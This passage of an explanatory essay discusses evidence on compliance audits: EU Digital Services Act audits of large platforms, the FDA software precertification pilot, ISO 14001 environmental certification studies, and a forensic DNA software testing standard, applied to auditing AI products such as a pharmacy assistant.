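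Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions in its first audit showed full compliance and that none was "adverse". A year later, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to provide proper systems for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram (Gaur, 2025, *EU charges Meta over illegal content systems under Digital Services Act*). It also accused Meta and TikTok of breaching the rules on researchers' access to data. These findings were preliminary, and Meta could still contest them. They did not contradict EY's audit conclusions on Facebook, because EY had given none on those rules.

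TikTok's case was similar. KPMG reached no conclusion on the main rule about the platform's public archive of advertisements. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission then published preliminary findings against TikTok's advertising transparency in May 2025 and later accepted binding commitments to fix the problems.

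FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, examined X's risk assessments even though the Commission had opened proceedings about them. It reported that it had not seen evidence that the assessments were robust and effective. However, Chapman notes that FTI lacked the resources to carry out the substantive tests it had planned for X's recommender system.

X's next auditor, BDO, was more cautious. Its *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, which covers August 2024 to June 2025, gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation. BDO argues that without the Commission's reasons and criteria, it could not identify all the risks or design suitable procedures. That is a fair reason not to predict the Commission's decision, but an auditor's job is to form its own judgement. A financial auditor who learned that the tax authorities were investigating a client would normally examine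 the client's tax figures more closely.

BDO's overall opinion was negative, but it would have been "positive with comments" if not for the ten missing conclusions. The Commission then fined X €120 million, its first major fine under the DSA, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026). The decision concerned X's blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. BDO had given no conclusion on the rules covering these three areas.

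### Results of the second round

Audit results improved in the second round, which covered 23 services. KPMG (2026) compared the two rounds and found that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in the system appearing to work.

The figures count auditors' conclusions rather than their tests, so they cannot show whether auditors began to do more behavioral testing. Platforms may have fixed the faults from the first round or become better at documenting their compliance. The percentages also add up to 100 without a category for provisions on which an auditor gave no conclusion. If the count leaves those provisions out, a platform's results could improve because the Commission opened an investigation into its weakest area and the auditor then gave no conclusion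 on it.

BDO's report on X illustrates another limit. For 14 obligations that no event had triggered during the audit period, the firm assessed only the design of X's processes and controls. If no crisis has occurred, for example, an auditor can do little more than assess how a platform's crisis procedures are designed. The audit then provides no evidence that the procedures would work.

### Testing with simulated users

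Solarova and colleagues propose that official auditors add the tests with simulated users that outside researchers already run on live platforms.

TikTok tells users why it recommended a video, but one study found that these explanations can be false. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on the platform's explanations would have repeated the error.

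In a worked example, an auditor tests whether a platform profiles minors for advertising. The auditor creates one group of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and EU locations. Each account builds up a viewing history by searching for videos on its topic, such as gaming or fitness, then uses the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. If the minors do not see significantly fewer advertisements related to their interests than the adults do, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

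This rule needs work before an auditor could use it. With too few accounts, even a large difference could fail to reach statistical significance, so a platform that obeyed the law could appear to break it. A platform that profiled minors half as often as adults could pass, although the law bans profiling minors altogether. A platform might also show gaming advertisements beside gaming videos to everyone, which requires no personal data.

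A better test would keep age constant and change only the history. The auditor could give half of the 15-year-old accounts a gaming history and half a fitness history, then have all of them watch the same videos. If the advertisements still differed according to history, the platform would be using those histories. The auditor would need enough accounts to detect a small difference, and would have to specify its size in advance. The auditor could also add accounts that claim to be adults but behave like 14-year-olds, to find out what happens to minors who lie about their age.

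The researchers acknowledge several drawbacks. Each platform needs its own software agents, which the auditor has to adjust for every question. Simulated users follow scripts and behave less naturally than people, and the scenarios cover only a small part of what users do. Other researchers have found it hard to replicate such studies. The method also provides no information about security practices, staffing or governance. The researchers therefore want it to supplement conventional audits, not replace them.

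An official auditor could overcome some of these problems more easily than an outside researcher. The platform has to give the auditor access to its data, staff and test environments, so the auditor could build realistic profiles from real usage records, then compare what the accounts were shown with the platform's logs. EY could have done this for YouTube by setting up accounts that imitated minors who had entered a false age, then checking the logs to see how the age model had classified them and which advertisements it had allowed.

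## Whether audited processes lead to better products in other fields

Relying on a developer's controls makes sense only if organisations with good processes tend to make good products. An auditor can see why a control such as the three-way match leads to a correct figure, but people have mostly assumed that a good development process as a whole leads to a good product. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence in 2011 that recommended practices make software more reliable, and AI developers have a much shorter record to examine. Medical regulators, however, have tried to act on this assumption, and researchers have measured a version of the link between process and product in factories.

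### The FDA's precertification pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews medical software one product at a time, under a legal framework for medical devices that dates from 1976. Developers update software far more often than that framework was designed for. In July 2017 the agency started a pilot to test whether it could assess a developer once and then review each of its products more lightly. It described the results in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

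FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* summarises the four steps of the planned program. The agency would appraise the developer's organisation, decide whether a given product needed review before sale, do a shortened review if so, and then check how the product performed in use. The appraisal covered 12 elements, including leadership, risk management, change control and testing.

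The FDA first tested the idea on products its staff had already reviewed, considering whether a summary of the appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. Then, for new products submitted by volunteers, the staff compared the ordinary review with a mock file that contained the appraisal and the shortened review. The FDA still made every real decision through the ordinary review.

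Reviewers could use either a one-line statement that the developer was precertified, if the agency expected them to look no further, or a full report that they could study in depth. Summaries of intermediate length raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. An AI auditor who receives a ten-page summary of a developer's governance would probably have the same trouble.

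The second test produced little because the agency had few products to try it on. It had limited the pilot to nine participants because a federal paperwork law requires special approval before an agency asks ten or more participants the same questions. It could also apply the approach only to "De Novo" submissions, a route for new types of device. Approving a product that way sets requirements for every later device that is substantially equivalent, including devices from companies outside the pilot. The agency also could not require participants to provide information beyond what existing law required.

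FDA staff found data on whether a process worked over time more useful in an appraisal than the written procedures. They collected 250 indicators and metrics, sorted into nine categories such as defects, complaints and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). They also noticed that organisations differed in maturity. Some could show that they had followed their procedures, while others could point to specific occasions when an indicator had led them to improve a product. The pharmacy assistant's developer could offer the second kind of evidence by showing an auditor a rise in complaints about children's doses and the change it made in response.

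The early appraisals had no preset criteria because the agency did not want to constrain the design too soon, so their conclusions were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

The FDA's most relevant conclusion for AI audits was that appraising an organisation could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it wanted more development work before it could say which needed no review beyond the appraisal. It still favored a future system in which appraisals would reduce the number of product reviews and limit the rest to clinical performance, cybersecurity and whatever else an appraisal cannot reveal.

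For the pharmacy assistant, clinical performance would mean the quality of its medication advice. An auditor who followed the FDA's reasoning could assess change control or complaint handling once for all of a developer's products, but would still test each product's advice.

The FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022 and said that such a program would need a new law. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, at least one expert who had warned early on that the FDA lacked the authority felt vindicated.

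The legal obstacles stopped the program, but a larger sample would not have shown whether good developers make safer software, because the pilot was not designed to test that. The FDA took it as one of its premises, stating that rigorous use of appropriate processes "results in high quality, safe, and effective medical device software". The pilot's two stated goals were to validate the parts of the appraisal and to see whether the mock files gave enough information for a decision. The published observations do not identify any participant, so outsiders cannot compare appraisals with product defects.

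Nine volunteers would have been a poor sample for that comparison anyway. With so few, a correlation between appraisal scores and defect rates would have had to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and developers who volunteer for an inspection of their quality culture may all be fairly good. Jones (2022), in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a mailing-list post whose title misnames the FDA, complained that the final report was "free of any 'key findings'". The complaint overlooks the report's conclusion about clinical performance, but it is right about the premise.

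### Environmental certificates and pollution

Researchers have come closer to measuring the link in environmental management. ISO 14001, published in 1996, resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in that it certifies a management system rather than a result. A factory must review its environmental practices, write an action plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. It must also commit to obeying environmental law, but it can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved. Because American regulators keep their own records of each large plant's emissions and violations, researchers can check what certified plants did.

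Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 plants subject to US air pollution rules, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. On average, regulators had listed a plant as out of compliance for 11.4% of the months in 2000 and 2001, or about 2.7 months out of 24.

Better-run plants may be more likely to apply for a certificate, so comparing the two groups directly would not show the certificate's effect. Potoski and Prakash therefore used a two-step model. The first step estimated how likely each plant was to seek a certificate, given its size, emissions, inspections, past violations and location. The second estimated months out of compliance, correcting for unmeasured differences between plants that joined and those that did not.

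Certification lowered the share of months out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months over the two years. With only 151 certified plants, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about a week to about three and a half months.

The estimates from the first step also imply that the plants most likely to apply had been out of compliance for a little under half of 1995 and 1996, which complicates the idea that only the best firms seek certificates. Potoski and Prakash suggest that these plants had the most to gain from a better reputation, while plants that always complied may not have needed one.

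The correction works best with a factor that makes a plant more likely to seek a certificate but doesn't otherwise affect its compliance. Potoski and Prakash used past emissions, arguing that US air rules mostly govern a plant's equipment and reporting, not how much it emits. But a plant with high emissions might also have more equipment that can break down, which would weaken the argument. Potoski and Prakash report that the result does not depend on this choice, although without such a factor the correction relies on a statistical assumption about how the unmeasured factors are distributed.

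A companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), examined pollution itself at more than 3,000 plants and found that the certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others, again after adjusting for the plants' histories and self-selection.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Potoski and Prakash cite research on Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own management program, which did not appear to reduce its members' emissions. A study in Mexico drew on more than 80,000 facilities and matched plants with ISO 14001 certificates to similar plants without them. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified, but after certification, regulators fined the certified plants just as often as the similar uncertified ones.

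One explanation for the mixed results is that plants with the same certificate can operate very differently. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities overall. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than their uncertified counterparts, while those that had implemented it poorly did not. Good implementation may partly reflect good management in general, so the comparison does not prove that the standard caused the better performance. Still, the finding gives auditors a reason to test whether controls operate instead of accepting a certificate as proof that they do.

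The wider literature does not settle the question. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed 94 studies published between 1996 and 2015, selected from 2,796 candidates for their relevance and methods. They described the findings as often contradictory, partly because researchers measured different things, from waste and emissions to corporate image and staff awareness. They also judged much of the literature too similar in approach, which tended to give "quite predictable and optimistic results". Erauskin‐Tolosa, Zubeltzu‐Jaka and colleagues (2020), in *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance*, also called the earlier findings "scattered and inconclusive", but two of the four researchers had worked on the 2017 review, so their judgement is not fully independent.

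Any benefit from ISO 14001 may carry over to AI for some faults but not others. Potoski and Prakash think that the standard's audits discourage deliberate violations and that its management system helps staff who do not know the rules or overlook a problem. They had no direct evidence for either mechanism. Anthropic's missing training dataset was an oversight of this kind, and a better management system might have caught it. But the filter in the subliminal learning experiment worked as designed, so managing it more carefully would not have changed the result.

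### Certificates that predict without improving anything

An auditor deciding how much to test only needs to know whether certified developers have better products, not whether certification is the reason.

Suppose 100 developers sell pharmacy assistants and claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations are unsafe. Half the developers are careful, and 10% of their assistants fail to meet the claim. The other half are careless, and 50% of their assistants fail to meet it. Forty careful developers and ten careless ones get a certificate, which does not change their assistants. The last column shows how many clean tests an auditor would need to reduce the chance of a bad assistant to 5%, using the Bayesian calculation and its simplified good and bad assistants.

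| Group | Developers | Assistants that break the claim | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 50 | 9 (18%) | 1,428 |
| Uncertified | 50 | 21 (42%) | 2,621 |
| Everyone, if certificates were compulsory | 100 | 30 (30%) | 2,097 |

Although the certificate has no effect on quality, an auditor could justify testing certified developers less, provided that someone had measured the 18%. That justification disappears once a law or a large customer requires every developer to have a certificate, because the careless ones then get it too. An auditor who still used 18% would stop after 1,428 clean tests with a 9.3% chance that the assistant was bad, nearly twice the target. Legislators who make audits compulsory, as Illinois has, therefore need evidence that audits improve developers, not just that better developers volunteer for them.

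Mexico's Clean Industry Program, another voluntary environmental certificate, seems to have worked mainly by sorting firms. Foster and Gutierrez (2016) found that plants with lower compliance costs were more likely to get certified, and that regulators appeared to use the certificates to decide where to inspect. Judging by remotely sensed estimates of local air quality, certification did little to change the certified firms' own emissions, but emissions fell overall because regulators inspected more and chose their targets better.

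Something similar could work for AI if auditors used certificates to shift testing from certified developers to uncertified ones. But the Mexican regulators did not cut the total, so their result would not support an audit firm that tested certified developers less and kept the savings.

### Meeting a testing standard without achieving its aims

A certificate can predict product quality only if its requirements are hard to meet with a poor product or a poor test. ASB 018, the standard for testing the DNA software that US forensic laboratories use, shows how a standard can be too easy to meet. Jin and colleagues broke it into individual requirements and read each one as permissively as its wording allowed. They then searched five test reports from four laboratories, more than 280 pages in all, for passages that could satisfy each requirement, and all five reports passed.

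Three of the five reports predate the standard, which came out in 2020, and a fourth, from 2021, does not mention it. A laboratory could therefore comply without changing anything it already did. If developers could do the same with an AI management standard, any advantage certified developers had over others would come from selection.

The reports also show that a compliant test can leave out errors that occur in real use. When New York City's laboratory tested one version of the software, its analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The software relies on that estimate, and it then sometimes missed people who had contributed. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a criminal case. The pharmacy developer would make the same mistake if every test customer correctly stated the strength of their tablets, since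 real customers sometimes misremember it.

None of the laboratories clearly stated in advance what performance it would accept. Maryland's laboratory reported that the software wrongly implicated people in up to 1.3% of comparisons and missed true contributors in up to 16%, and described the software as performing "as expected". To check whether repeated runs agree, Maryland used one sample and New York used eight. The standard called for "sufficient" testing but did not specify an amount.

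Such compliance can still influence court decisions. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court treated the software's compliance with forensic standards, including those of the body that wrote ASB 018, as a reason to admit its results.

The study has limits as evidence about certification. It covers only five of the hundred or so reports that Jin and colleagues expect to exist, and all five concern the same program. Its permissive reading of the standard shows what the standard allows, but a strict accreditation body might reject some of the reports. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software, so they know the field but may have a conflict of interest. The study also did not compare the error rates of laboratories that follow the standard and laboratories that do not.

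Their remedies would also suit AI standards. They recommend that a standard name who must do each task, state the minimum work, and require the intermediate steps that later ones depend on. For the pharmacy assistant, the standard could require the developer to write down, before it runs a test, which customers it expects and what failure rate it will accept. It could also state whether an outside party must do the grading. An auditor could check each of these requirements from records, and the developer could not satisfy them just by writing that it had considered the matter.

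### Measuring the link for AI developers

ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023, but researchers could study it much as they studied ISO 14001. They would put the same private test questions to assistants from certified and uncertified developers and have pharmacists grade the answers without knowing which developers were certified. Comparing the grades would show whether certification predicts better advice. To find out whether certification improves advice, the researchers would test developers before and after certification and compare the change with that of developers still waiting for an audit.

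Such a study would take far more work than the pollution studies, because no regulator already records how often each assistant gives unsafe advice. If 18% of certified developers' assistants and 42% of other developers' assistants failed to meet the claim, the study would need about 53 assistants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing all 106 against a rate of 1 in 1,000, with 2,995 conversations each, would take pharmacists about 26,000 hours.

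A study of more common faults, such as failing to refer a customer with alarming symptoms, might need only 300 conversations per assistant and about 2,650 hours. Its results would help assess the claim of 1 in 1,000 only if developers who avoid the common faults also avoid the rare ones. Researchers could check that on a few of the assistants.

Since a certificate usually lasts three years and a developer may release a new version every few weeks, the researchers would also have to test several versions from each developer. If quality varied widely between versions, a certificate would be weak evidence of the next version's quality, even if certified developers did better on average.
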